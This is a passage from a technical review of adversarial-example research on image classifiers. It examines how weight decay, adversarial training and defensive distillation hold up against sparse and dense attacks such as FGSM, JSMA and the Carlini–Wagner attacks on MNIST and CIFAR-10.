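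For FGSM, the corresponding limit is half the largest difference between the two mean images at any pixel. The two means can differ by at most 1 at any pixel, so the limit is at most 0.5. This fits Galloway and colleagues' observation that training converged at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and failed at 0.5.

Even below the limit, FGSM training concentrates the weights. While most of the shifted images are misclassified, the loss is nearly linear, and putting weight on a pixel lowers the loss only if the class averages at that pixel differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, they must differ by more than half the grey scale, which rules out most of the image. Galloway and colleagues observed the same outcome during training. The L1 norm of the weights kept shrinking until few non-zero weights remained, and these then changed a lot. The classifier always reached this solution, whatever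 its initial weights and even with L2 decay of strength 0.05 added. Dense adversarial training therefore produced a classifier that depends on a small number of pixels, which favours a sparse attacker.

They prefer weight decay partly because it never moves an image across the boundary, and they consider it stable at any strength. Their formula is not quite that stable, because it does not square the norm, so a large enough $\lambda$ also sets every weight to zero. Ordinary weight decay squares the norm, so the weights shrink but keep a useful direction.

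### Dense attacks at 0.25

Galloway and colleagues initialised the weights of their main model, Expert-L2, to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7 instead of random values, then trained it for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty of strength 0.05. The table compares it with the other classifiers under FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the error in the last column.

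| Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no further training | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| Expert-L2 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 32 | not stated | 25% |
| FGSM training at ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

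Galloway and colleagues present the fall from 99% to 59% as a 40-point gain for a loss of 2.4 points of clean accuracy, but 39 of those points were present before training started. Adam, the optimiser they used, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. Over 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001, no weight could move much more than 0.1 from its starting value. Expert-L2 is therefore mostly a hand-built nearest-centroid classifier, and its score is weak evidence of what the penalty did during training.

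The run from random weights is better evidence because it reached its solution without a hand-built start. Its error under attack was still 35 points below the baseline. Galloway and colleagues also report that training from scratch with L2 decay eventually leads to roughly the same weights as their hand-built start, as the scaling argument predicts. However, the 99% comes from another group's training run, so the two runs may differ in more than $\lambda$.

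Weight decay also raises the error on clean images to 4%, two and a half times the baseline's, on a problem that is easy for people. Whether the 40-point gain under attack justifies this depends on how realistic the attack is, and its perturbation limit of 0.25 is about eight times the usual cap on CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues show attacked digits in which the average 3 is clearly visible on top of a 7, and they call these images ambiguous even to a human. Tanay and Griffin had already questioned in 2016 whether such images should count as adversarial, because the changes are easy to see and look like the difference between the two digits.

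L1 decay did better than L2 here, as expected for a dense attack on a linear classifier, but Galloway and colleagues still prefer L2.

Under the printed L1 objective, any $\lambda$ of 0.25 or more would set every weight to zero, because no weight can lower the average loss by more than a quarter of its size. The paper reports working classifiers at 3.25 and above, so its code must scale the penalty in a way the formula does not show. The values of $\lambda$ in the table are therefore not comparable with those in other work, and equal values do not make the L1 and L2 penalties equally strong.

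### Why researchers had set weight decay aside

The L1 result contradicts an opinion that had stood since 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues compared FGSM training with L1 decay and judged that L1 decay overestimates an attacker's power. In adversarial training, the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is inside $\zeta$, so its effect fades once the classifier is confidently right, whereas L1 decay adds the term outside $\zeta$, where it keeps shrinking the weights. They argued that the overestimate is even greater in networks with several classes or layers, where one change cannot exploit all the weights at once.

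In a brief experiment, they trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST with L1 decay in the first layer. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck at over 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single data point and that nobody had tried weight decay on the logistic regression itself. They add that later researchers mostly repeated the conclusion without testing it again.

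Their objection is fair. The 2014 experiment does not report the penalised networks' error under attack, so it shows that L1 decay was hard to use in one network, but not that it fails as a defence. It also has no bearing on L2 decay or sparse attacks. Researchers have since returned to weight decay within adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani adjust its strength automatically at each training step and report large gains in adversarial robustness.

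### A sparse attack built from two models' weights

For the sparse attack, Galloway and colleagues looked at two classifiers, one trained on FGSM attacks at 0.25 and the other with L1 decay at $\lambda=15$. They located the largest and smallest weights and set a few pixels at those positions to 1, as if they were ink.

The classifier trained on FGSM attacks fell to chance accuracy at about 20 changed pixels, or 2.6% of the image. The number depended on the $\varepsilon$ used in training. Expert-L2 lost accuracy slowly and predictably, and Galloway and colleagues call it "reasonably robust" to both the sparse and the dense attack. The undefended classifier, which FGSM had defeated, was also robust to the sparse attack.

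In this experiment, L2 weight decay did better than dense adversarial training, but no better than having no defence. If anything, the paper's wording suggests that the undefended model did slightly better. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that weight decay adds protection against sparse attacks.

It does not give much evidence against weight decay either, because the attack was not equally strong against all the classifiers. Galloway and colleagues call it a black-box attack, which is accurate for Expert-L2 and the undefended model, since the attacker used other models' weights. But the adversarially trained classifier was attacked with pixels chosen partly from its own weights, which makes the attack close to white-box. The paper describes no version with pixels chosen from the weights of Expert-L2 or the undefended model. Galloway and colleagues acknowledge using expert knowledge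 to design the attack. They defend it as something a determined attacker could discover and as a simulation of dead pixels in a camera, but dead pixels would not normally line up with one model's most important weights.

An adapted attack would have been easy, since sorting the pixels by their effect on the score gives the worst case for any linear classifier. Such an attack differs from what Galloway and colleagues did in three ways:

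- It uses the weights of the classifier under attack.
- It takes the digit's class into account. Adding ink where the weight is large and positive pushes the score towards 3, which fools the classifier about a 7 but makes a 3 safer.
- It can erase ink as well as add it.

The published curves are therefore only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and these bounds are probably much looser for Expert-L2 and the undefended model than for the classifier trained on FGSM attacks.

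The dense results allow a rough guess at how the adapted attack would perform. FGSM at 0.25 lowers the score by at most a quarter of the total absolute weight. It fooled Expert-L2 on 59% of the digits, so at least that share have a margin below a quarter of the total. A sparse attacker can move a pixel by 1 instead of 0.25, so changing pixels that together hold a quarter of the weight gives the same drop. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 pixels matter and their absolute weights decline evenly from the largest to zero. Then the 40 heaviest pixels hold a quarter of the total. The attacker would need somewhat more than 40, because some of them already have the harmful value.

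The same reasoning makes the undefended model's result look doubtful. If the model resembled the 2014 baseline, which FGSM fooled on 99% of the digits, nearly every digit had a margin below a quarter of the total weight. It would then match Expert-L2 against an adapted sparse attack only if its weights were much more evenly spread, and nothing in its training encourages that. It more likely seems robust because the attack used pixels chosen for other models. An adapted attack might therefore show a real advantage for L2 decay over no defence, but Galloway and colleagues did not run one on this problem.

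The classifier trained on FGSM attacks has the opposite weakness. FGSM fooled it on only about 29% of the digits, so its margins are large compared with its total weight. But a quarter of that weight may be on just a few pixels, and its collapse at about 20 pixels is consistent with this.

### LeNet with weak and strong weight decay

Tanay and Griffin ran the controlled comparison that is missing from the 3-versus-7 experiment, though with a different kind of attack. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits, once with a weight decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1. Both networks trained for 50 passes through the training set with the same batch size, learning rate and momentum, so only the decay differed.

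Strong decay did not reduce clean accuracy. Test error was 1.2% with strong decay and 1.6% with weak decay, and the strongly penalised network overfitted less.

Tanay and Griffin took one random example of each digit and followed the gradient until the network assigned it to the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0, at a probability of about 0.95. Weight decay makes a network less confident by shrinking its outputs, which could make this target harder to reach without making the network more robust. To correct for this, they rescaled each network's outputs until its median confidence on the test set was 0.95. Fooling the strongly penalised network still required changes with a larger L2 norm, and the changes looked more like parts of digits.

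The evidence covers only ten images and two values of $\lambda$, neither of them zero. It also concerns L2 distance, which sets only a loose minimum for the number of pixels a sparse attacker must change. Even that minimum is uncertain, because Tanay and Griffin measured the lengths of the changes their attack found, and shorter ones may exist. A sparse attack could also need far more pixels than the minimum on either network, so the two networks might rank differently against sparse attacks.

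Tanay and Griffin wrote that weight decay seemed to help less as the network became more non-linear, and they left open whether better scaling of the outputs during training could change that. They thought deep networks would probably need "profoundly new ideas".

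## A small CIFAR-10 network with weight decay

For their CIFAR-10 experiment, Galloway and colleagues moved from a linear classifier to a four-layer network. They attacked it with random pixel swaps and with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which chooses features by their gradients. They compared it with a network about 250 times as large, which at the time had the highest reported accuracy under dense attacks on CIFAR-10.

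### The four networks

The small network has three convolutional layers, which slide filters over the image, and a final layer that computes the ten class scores. The first layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 × 8 pixels and moving two pixels at a time. The next two layers have 64 filters each. The network has about 184,800 weights. It has no biases, pooling or batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training.

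Galloway and colleagues trained this network for 250 epochs (passes through the training images) with the Adam optimiser and label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. They trained one version with L2 weight decay ($\lambda=0.001$) and one without, both from the same random seed.

The code they adapted has 64 filters in the first layer, but at that width they could recover training images in fine detail by adjusting a noise image until the network favoured a given class. They chose 32 filters, roughly the largest number that prevented this memorisation, to keep clean accuracy as high as possible. The small size was therefore itself a form of regularisation in both versions of the network.

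The two large networks come from Mądry and colleagues. Both are 32-layer WideResNets, a type of deep network with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. One had dense adversarial training and the other ordinary training.

Both small networks almost certainly had adversarial training, although the comparison looks like weight decay against adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues describe a procedure of 50 ordinary epochs followed by 200 epochs of dense adversarial training, and they say both small networks, with and without weight decay, were "trained per the above procedure". They also attribute the textured filters of the network without decay to adversarial training, and their abstract presents one small model that combines weight decay and adversarial training. Some doubt remains because they say they used adversarial training "when indicated", and the names of the small networks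 don't indicate it.

This training used the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and then brings it back within the permitted distance. The attack took seven steps of 2/255 and could change each colour value by at most 8/255, the settings that Mądry and colleagues had used. None of the four networks trained on sparse attacks.

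| Network | Weights | Weight decay | Dense adversarial training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with decay | 184,800 | 0.001 | almost certainly | not stated, probably 63% to 88% |
| Small, without decay | 184,800 | none | almost certainly | not stated |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | about 46 million | probably some | yes | about 88% |
| Ordinary WideResNet | about 46 million | not stated | no | 95.2% |

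The paper's text doesn't give the small networks' clean accuracies, and says only that the one with decay was less accurate than the adversarially trained WideResNet. A similar small network gives an idea of how much accuracy was lost. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) trained one with 64 filters in the first layer, a decay of 0.05 and much larger changes during adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 56%, which they report as 31.7% below that of the adversarially trained WideResNet. If they mean percentage points, the WideResNet's clean accuracy was about 88%.

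The 2018 network with weight decay must have had a clean accuracy above 56%, because it still classified 63.1% of images correctly after heavy random swapping, which is very unlikely to raise accuracy. Its clean accuracy was therefore probably between 63% and 88%. That is at most about 25 points lower than the adversarially trained WideResNet's and between 7 and 32 points lower than the ordinary WideResNet's.

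### Random pixel swaps

The first attack swaps colour values between random positions in the same image, so the overall set of values stays the same. Galloway and colleagues swapped red, green and blue values separately, with budgets ranging from very small to nearly the whole image. They averaged each accuracy curve over three runs and found very little variation between runs.

The table lists the budgets with specific reported results. The third column gives the share of pixels that would have at least one changed channel if the swapped values were placed independently at random.

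| Features swapped | Colour values | Pixels affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 154 | 14% | The small network with decay overtakes the ordinary WideResNet |
| About 11% | 338 | 30% | It also overtakes the adversarially trained WideResNet |
| 26% | 799 | 60% | Small with decay 63.1%, adversarially trained WideResNet 31.7%, ordinary WideResNet 15.4% |

At 26%, the small network with decay was twice as accurate as the adversarially trained WideResNet and four times as accurate as the ordinary one. Differences in clean accuracy don't explain this gap. The small network kept at least 72% of its clean accuracy, assuming that was no higher than 88%, while the adversarially trained WideResNet kept about 36% and the ordinary one 16%.

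But the small network does not lead at the budgets researchers normally use for sparse attacks. Twenty pixels contain at most 60 colour values, or 2% of the features, and at 2% both WideResNets were still ahead. The small network overtook both only after about 30% of the pixels had been swapped. Galloway and colleagues use sample images to argue that a person can still recognise the objects at these high budgets. The swaps are a reasonable test of resistance to heavy noise, but a poor test of resistance to changes in a few pixels.

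Swaps are also mild compared with what a sparse attacker is allowed to do. Each new value comes from the same image, so extreme colours appear only if the image already contains them. A value moved to an area of similar colour changes very little. The attack also does not search for damaging positions. Galloway and colleagues call it a weak black-box attack.

The two WideResNets share an architecture, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of dense adversarial training. With 26% of features swapped, the adversarially trained network was twice as accurate as the ordinary one. It was probably also more accurate at 5%, where the small network had caught up with the ordinary WideResNet but not yet with the adversarially trained one. Dense adversarial training had made a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s more vulnerable to a sparse attack, but here it made a network less vulnerable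 to random swaps. This contradicts the idea that it generally worsens a model's other weaknesses, at least for this kind of noise.

### The same network with and without decay

Only the comparison between the two small networks isolates weight decay. Galloway and colleagues report that the network with weight decay was more accurate at every swap budget. The gain was largest when less than 20% of the features were swapped and when between 40% and 90% were. They don't state its size in the text.

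This is evidence for weight decay, since the architecture, training procedure and random seed were the same. The range below 20% includes the small budgets that matter for sparse attacks. The range from 40% to 90% matters much less, because randomly swapping 40% of the colour values already affects 78% of the pixels.

The gain may come largely from better generalisation, though. A network that classifies more clean images correctly will usually also classify more slightly damaged ones correctly, even if damage lowers its accuracy just as much. The results under dense PGD attacks suggest something like this. For changes of up to about 16/255, the two small networks lost accuracy at similar rates, and the one without decay was usually 3 to 6 points less accurate, with a maximum difference of 6.8 points at 5/255. One would expect this pattern if decay had raised clean accuracy by a few points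 and changed little else. Beyond 16/255 the network without decay was slightly more accurate, but by then accuracy had fallen to about 15%.

If that is what happened, weight decay improved accuracy under small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. That is useful to a defender, but a more modest result than making the network less sensitive to changed pixels. Comparing the clean accuracies of the two small networks would show how much of the gain existed before any swapping.

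Decay also changed the first layer's filters. Some went to exactly zero and the others became smoother, while the filters trained without decay had a rough texture. A smooth filter gives neighbouring pixels similar weights, so isolated random errors tend to cancel out. This would help against random swaps, but an attacker can choose changes that all push the score the same way, so they don't cancel.

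The comparison uses one trained network of each kind. The three runs for each swap curve seem to repeat only the random attack, so their low variation doesn't show how much the result would differ between training runs.

### How JSMA chooses pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA. The attack needs the network's weights and a target class $t$, the wrong label the attacker wants. For each feature $x_i$, it computes how fast the network's output $F_j$ for every class $j$ changes as $x_i$ increases.

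A useful feature raises the target class and lowers the other classes combined. Few single features do both, so JSMA looks at pairs. For a pair of features $p$ and $q$, it computes

$$\alpha=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i},\qquad \beta=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i},$$

where $\alpha$ is the pair's effect on the target class and $\beta$ its effect on all the others. Papernot and colleagues give an example. One feature has a target derivative of 5, but raising it also raises the other classes slightly, with a derivative of 0.1. A second feature lowers the other classes strongly, at −6, but also lowers the target, at −0.5. Neither qualifies alone. Together they have $\alpha=4.5$ and $\beta=-5.9$, so the pair qualifies.

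The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Discard every pair for which $\alpha$ is not positive or $\beta$ is not negative, and pick the remaining pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. In the example this product is 26.55.
3. Set both features to their maximum value and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now predicts the target class, if the budget is used up, or if no suitable pair is left. Otherwise return to step 1.

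A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of features at the first step. A 1% budget allows 15 steps, or 30 changed features, and a 5% budget allows 76 steps.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, trying all nine wrong labels for each image. When allowed to change up to 14.5% of the pixels, the attack produced the chosen label in 97.1% of cases, and successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. A version that lowers pixel values instead of raising them succeeded in only 64.7% of cases.

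JSMA is much stronger than random swapping but much weaker than a worst-case search. It never undoes a change, even one that later changes make unnecessary. It also doesn't account for how far a feature can still move. The exact attack on a linear classifier multiplies each weight by that distance, whereas JSMA uses only the derivative. It can therefore use part of its budget on a colour value of 0.95 with a large derivative, although that value can rise by only 0.05. The derivatives also describe small changes, while the attack makes the largest change the scale allows.

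The fixed target and fixed direction also restrict the attack. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) removes both restrictions. At each step, its version searches over every class and both directions, and it stops as soon as the network gives any wrong label. With no limit on the budget, it broke 99.9% of the images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 84.5% clean accuracy had classified correctly. It changed 17.4 features on average, or about 0.6% of the total, so a 1% budget does not necessarily mean a weak attack when any wrong label will do.

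### The JSMA results

Galloway and colleagues ran JSMA against the small network with weight decay and the adversarially trained WideResNet. They tried all nine wrong labels for each source image, giving 90 attacks for ten images and 900 for a hundred. The two right-hand columns of the table are recalculated from their figures.

| Budget | Source images | Success, WideResNet | Success, small with decay | Features per successful attack, WideResNet | Features per successful attack, small with decay |
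|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 33% | 20% | 18 | 17 |
| 2% | 10 | 58% | 52% | 27 | 30 |
| 3% | 10 | 81% | 69% | 38 | 39 |
| 4% | 10 | 86% | 81% | 41 | 47 |
| 5% | 10 | 89% | 88% | 44 | 53 |
| 1% | 100 | 28.4% | 26.9% | 15 | 15 |

The recalculation is necessary because the published averages for successful attacks are too low to be averages over successful attacks alone. With changes limited to 5% of the features, the published average change on the WideResNet is 1.28% for successful attacks and 1.8% for all attacks. But 89% of the attacks succeeded, so even if every failed attack changed the full 5%, the overall average could not exceed 1.69%. The figures are consistent if failed attacks were counted as zeros in the "successful" average. Dividing that average by the success rate corrects for this and gives 1.44%, or about 44 features.

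The small network with decay has the lower success rate in every row, and Galloway and colleagues present this as an advantage at all the budgets they tried. The statistical support is thin. The row with 100 images has the most data, and its percentages correspond to 256 successes against the WideResNet and 242 against the small network, a difference of 14 in 900. If all the attacks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

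$$\sqrt{\frac{0.284\times0.716}{900}+\frac{0.269\times0.731}{900}}\approx 0.021 .$$

The 1.5-point gap is about 0.7 standard errors. A 95% interval runs from 5.6 points in favour of the small network to 2.6 points in favour of the WideResNet, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

The attacks are not independent either. Each image is the starting point for nine of them, and an image that lies close to one wrong class may lie close to others. If outcomes on the same image had a correlation of, say, 0.3, the standard error would be 1.8 times as large. Using the same images for both networks would make an image-by-image comparison more precise, but that requires the individual results.

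The gaps are larger in the rows with ten images, at 13 points for a budget of 1% and 12 points for 3%. Each is about two standard errors under the same generous assumption of independence. But with a hundred images, the gap at 1% shrank to 1.5 points, which suggests that the choice of the ten images produced most of it. The first five rows also aren't independent evidence, because they seem to use the same ten images, and an attack that succeeds within 1% of the features also succeeds within any larger budget.

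The comparison works against the small network because Galloway and colleagues included images that a network misclassified before any attack. For each such image, one of the nine target labels is the label the network already gives, so that attack succeeds without changing the image. If the small network misclassified 30% of the clean images and the WideResNet 12%, these automatic successes would add 3.3 points to the attack success rate on the small network and 1.3 points to the rate on the WideResNet. The small network's advantage on correctly classified images could then be about 2 points larger than the table shows, though still within the range of chance.

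### From success rates to robust accuracy

These success rates are measured per attack, but robust accuracy is measured per image, and an image is broken if JSMA reaches any of its nine wrong labels. The network with fewer successful attacks could therefore have more broken images. At 1%, the 256 successes against the WideResNet could have fallen on as few as 29 of the hundred images or on all of them, so its robust accuracy on those images could be anything from 0% to 71%. The 242 successes against the small network must have fallen on at least 27 images, so its range is 0% to 73%.

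With a larger budget of 4% of the features, JSMA succeeded in 73 of 90 attacks (81%) on the small network. Eight images can account for at most 72 successes, so JSMA broke at least nine of the ten images. The same is true of the WideResNet, with 77 successes, so each network's robust accuracy on these images was at most 10%.

The small network with decay kept an accuracy of 63.1% with about 800 colour values randomly swapped. JSMA needed to change no more than about 123 to get nine of ten images misclassified, when the attacker could pick whichever wrong label was easiest to reach. Ten images is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Changing well-chosen features is far more damaging than changing random ones, so the 63.1% is very weak evidence of how well this network would resist a sparse attack.

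Even the JSMA figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the paper reports no JSMA result for the small network without decay. It therefore does not test whether weight decay helps against a guided sparse attack on CIFAR-10.

### Size, depth and decay

The small network with decay differs from the adversarially trained WideResNet in depth, number of weights, filter size, batch normalisation and length of training. It also trained on ordinary images for the first 50 epochs. The small networks very probably had dense adversarial training as well, so the comparison tests a small, strongly regularised network against a very large one when both have adversarial training. It doesn't test weight decay as a replacement for adversarial training.

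The larger network probably already had some weight decay, since Galloway, Taylor and Moussa retrained it with decay "one or two more orders of magnitude" stronger, which only makes sense if there was some before. Its test accuracy then stayed at or below 30%. They left all the other settings unchanged, so better tuning might have helped, but a defender can't simply add strong decay to a large network and expect the benefits seen in a small one.

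Depth is one possible reason. In a plain network without biases or normalisation, multiplying the weights of every layer by $c$ multiplies the class scores by $c^l$, where $l$ is the number of layers. Shrinking all the weights by 10% reduces the scores to 66% of their original size with four layers and to 3% with 32. Galloway and colleagues use this relation to extend their scaling account of weight decay to deep networks. The relation fits their small network well but doesn't describe a WideResNet, which has batch normalisation. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa suggest starting from smaller models that can handle strong weight decay.

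Another finding makes it doubtful that weight decay caused the crossovers between the small and the large networks. Under dense PGD attacks, as under random swaps, the small network with decay was less accurate than the adversarially trained WideResNet at small budgets and more accurate at large ones, overtaking it at about 40/255. Galloway and colleagues found that the more a model underfitted, the more gradually its accuracy fell and the earlier it overtook the WideResNet. They could produce this effect by switching to a different optimiser or by restricting the network's internal values to two levels. So a crossover can appear without extra weight decay, because a model starts with lower accuracy and declines more slowly. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "frog" loses no accuracy under attack.

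The choice of budget also matters, because the small network looks far more robust if only the result at 26% of features is reported, and the opposite if only the result at 2% is.

### The invitation to attack the model

Galloway and colleagues knew that a single budget can mislead, so they varied the size of the random swaps until the accuracies approached chance, which revealed the crossover points. They advise other researchers to do the same with several attacks not used in training, which is good practice. They didn't do this with JSMA, which they ran only up to 5% of the features, but its success rates were already 88% and 89%, so larger budgets could have shown little more.

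They consider the swaps enough to show that their models are significantly more robust to at least one L0-limited attack, which is correct for budgets above 11% of the features. They also say that the WideResNets with dense adversarial training are unlikely to do better than their small network over a similar range under *any* L0 attack, and invite others to prove them wrong by attacking the trained model, which they released with their code.

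Their evidence doesn't support such a broad prediction. The WideResNet already did better under random swaps at small budgets, and the JSMA results showed no reliable difference. A stronger attack on the released model would give a better estimate of its robust accuracy, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of weight decay. That would require running the same attack on the small network without decay, at the same pixel budgets and on the same images, and training both networks several times.

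## Defensive distillation and other ways of smoothing outputs

Defensive distillation had already looked far stronger than it was when tested against JSMA, the attack that Galloway and colleagues ran on their CIFAR-10 networks. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Distillation cut JSMA's success rate on handwritten digits from 96% to under 1%, but in 2016 a small change to the attack brought the rate back to 96%.

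### Two temperatures

A network's last layer converts its class scores, or logits, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Distillation adds a temperature $T$ to it:

$$F_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}e^{z_l/T}} .$$

Ordinary networks use $T=1$. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one pushes them towards 0 and 1, but the class with the largest logit stays the same. Defensive distillation has four steps:

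1. Train a network on the usual labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these soft labels might be 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and deploy the second network.

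Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the network from fitting individual images too closely. They also expected the temperature to make it less sensitive to its input. With $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to feature $x_j$, probability $i$ changes at the rate

$$\partial_j F_i=\frac1T\,F_i\Big(\partial_j z_i-\sum_{l=1}^{n}F_l\,\partial_j z_l\Big),$$

which shrinks as $T$ grows if the logits stay fixed. They suggested that the weights retain this lower sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1, and noted that the idea needed further formal analysis.

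However, the logits grow with $T$. Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, which correspond to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. To produce the same probabilities at $T=100$, a network needs logits of 400, 100 and 0. Its logits also respond 100 times as strongly to each pixel, which cancels the factor $1/T$.

At deployment the temperature drops to 1 but the logits stay large. The second class now has a probability of $e^{-300}$, or about $5\times10^{-131}$. The derivative of that probability with respect to its own logit is also about $5\times10^{-131}$, compared with 0.044 in the ordinary network. 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. Yet if the distilled network's logits are exactly 100 times the ordinary network's for every image, the two networks label every image identically,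 including attacked ones.

### JSMA against the distilled networks

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they ran 900 attacks, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for 100 test images. JSMA could change at most 112 features, which is 14.3% of the pixels in an MNIST image or 3.6% of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. In CIFAR-10, 112 colour values are spread over 38 to 112 pixels. The table gives the share of attacks that reached their target label.

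| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

The paper's text gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures, with 89.9% before distillation and 16.76% at temperature 20, but the trend is the same. Clean accuracy hardly changed. At temperature 20 it went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10, and no temperature lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

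Distillation at temperature 1 gave little or no protection against JSMA, so training a second network on the first one's outputs was not enough by itself. The attack's success rate fell only as the temperature rose.

Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average smallest change an attacker had to make on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at temperature 20. But this average mostly reflects the limit of 112 pixels at which JSMA stopped, and is weak evidence of how many pixels an attacker needs. Almost 99% of the attacks at that temperature failed, and 13.79% is 108 pixels, just under the limit.

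On CIFAR-10, distillation at temperature 100 raised the number of test images with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Confidence measurements suggest that the network's outputs were saturated, although Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as evidence of a smoother model. Distillation trains on softened probabilities, yet the deployed network's average confidence in its correct predictions works out at 99.6% after distillation at temperature 20.

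The distillation paper did not compare distillation with weight decay. One of its requirements was that a defence preserve clean accuracy, and it rejected weight decay as a cause of underfitting. Galloway and colleagues object that harm to accuracy should be one criterion for judging a defence, since any cut-off for "serious harm" is arbitrary. They also report that the distillation paper's first author told them he considers adversarial examples partly a result of overfitting.

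### The attack with rescaled logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST networks at temperature 100, with clean accuracies of 99.4% without distillation and 99.1% with it. They then made three changes to JSMA:

- They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored usable gradients.
- They replaced the product in JSMA's selection rule with a difference.
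- They chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made the search much faster without reducing its success.

With these changes, the attack picks the pixel $p$ with the largest value of

$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p}-\sum_{j}\frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p},$$

where $\hat F$ is the softmax of the rescaled logits and $t$ is the target class. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum is zero and the rule simply picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

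The adapted attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.6% of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner report 4.7% because they count 768 pixels. Against the network without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

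Carlini and Wagner (2016) built a stronger L0 attack in a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The attack first finds a successful perturbation with a small L2 norm, allowing every pixel to change. It then restores the pixel that contributes least, keeps it fixed, and repeats the search with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. The search compares the target's logit with the largest of the others, so it avoids the saturated softmax.

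This attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. The table gives the average number of whole pixels it changed over the first 1,000 test images.

| Target label | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong label | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Random wrong label | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Hardest wrong label | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |

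Distillation raised the number of pixels an attack had to change by 9% to 25%. Some of that could be chance, because there was only one network of each kind. The average for the easiest wrong label also puts an upper limit on robust accuracy at 20 pixels. For the distilled CIFAR-10 network that average is 7.4 pixels, so at most 35% of the images can need 21 or more, and robust accuracy is at most 35%. The same calculation gives a limit of 28% for the ordinary network, and both true values could be far lower.

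The results for dense attacks on CIFAR-10 were less one-sided. For a random wrong label, the average L2 norm of the attack rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which fits the L0 results but understates the near-doubling in L2 distance. But on MNIST, they found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and L2 distance across networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, while JSMA's success rate fell steeply at higher temperatures, as in the original test.

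### A failed attack that looked like robustness

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking. Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describes how gradient masking creates a false sense of security.

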